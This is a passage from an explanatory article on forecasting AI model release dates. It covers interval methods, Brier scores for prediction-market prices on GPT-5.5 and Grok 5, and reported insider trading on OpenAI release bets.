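A change in model names can break the method. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon on 10, 12 and 18 November, and the new names replaced its Pro and Flash labels. A forecaster who treated the three as successive flagships would get an average interval of four days and predict the next release for 22 November. It is better to count them as one family, but that leaves only one date, so the forecaster must look to the previous generation for an interval.

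The method failed badly for Grok 4.8. xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August, the date given in The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. Repeating that single 35-day interval twice would have put Grok 4.8 on 21 October, but rewriting the software disrupted the schedule, and the model was still unreleased 46 days later. Prokerala reported that Musk had promised in June to release a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, so his stated plan would also have supported the wrong forecast.

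### Scoring forecasts and prediction markets

On Kalshi and Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if the answer is yes, so a price of 64 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 64%. The Brier score measures how far such a forecast was from the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is the outcome, 1 for yes or 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25.

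*Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that a week before 23 April 2026, Polymarket gave a 64% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5.5 by that date. OpenAI released it on 23 April, so the forecast scored (0.64 − 1)², or 0.13. The price rose to 93% after the Codex leak, and a forecast at that price would have scored 0.005, but by then it was the day of the release and there was almost nothing left to predict.

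The traders were much less accurate about Grok 5. The next table uses prices from 3 June for the three Grok questions.

| Question | Exchange | Days before deadline | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 by 23 April | Polymarket | 7 | 64% | yes | 0.13 |
| Grok 5 by 30 June | Polymarket | 27 | 6% | no | 0.004 |
| Grok 5 before 1 July | Kalshi | 28 | 14% | no | 0.02 |
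| Grok 5 before 1 October | Kalshi | 120 | 83% | no | 0.69 |

The average is 0.21, and the October question alone accounts for over four-fifths of the total. Kalshi's prices implied a 69% chance that Grok 5 would be released between July and September. Traders seem to have believed in a schedule that Musk's record gave good reason to doubt. Only about $3,200 had been traded on the October contract, so a few people could have set the price. Kalshi's prices also implied an 87% chance of a release before 2027, which now looks likely to be another large forecasting error.

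Four questions, three of them about one model, are too few to show how accurate these markets are. There seems to be no systematic record of their accuracy on model release dates, and the nearest evidence covers broader groups of questions. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* found a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 settled AI questions at Metaculus, a forecasting site that doesn't use betting. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 69 settled Metaculus questions and noted that a separate analysis from July 2021 had found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. Most of these questions had horizons of six months or more, so they are a poor guide to a launch expected next week.

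Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) analysed 5,703 settled Kalshi and Polymarket markets that might be useful to people who don't bet. Heavier trading was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. Accuracy had not improved since early 2025, and the author judged the AI markets too low in quality to help anyone make a decision. Useful markets had a median trading volume of about $42,000, 13 times that of the October Grok contract.

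Prediction-market prices may be better informed close to a launch, partly because some traders know the release date. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. OpenAI later fired an employee over prediction-market trades, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The report also described 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events, including some on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. A sudden price rise without news is therefore worth a closer look, though it may also come from one overconfident trader in a thin market.

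The Grok 5 forecast of 6% will score 0.004 if the model misses 10 February and 0.88 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 6%, forecasting 6% scores 0.056 on average, which is better than the 0.060 average for forecasting 0%, even though 0% would get a perfect score if the model misses the date. The difference is small on a single question, so a forecaster needs dozens of scored forecasts to learn whether the original percentages were accurate. Recording the date and the ratios with each forecast helps the forecaster work out whether a bad score came from the wrong base rate or from a single careless adjustment.
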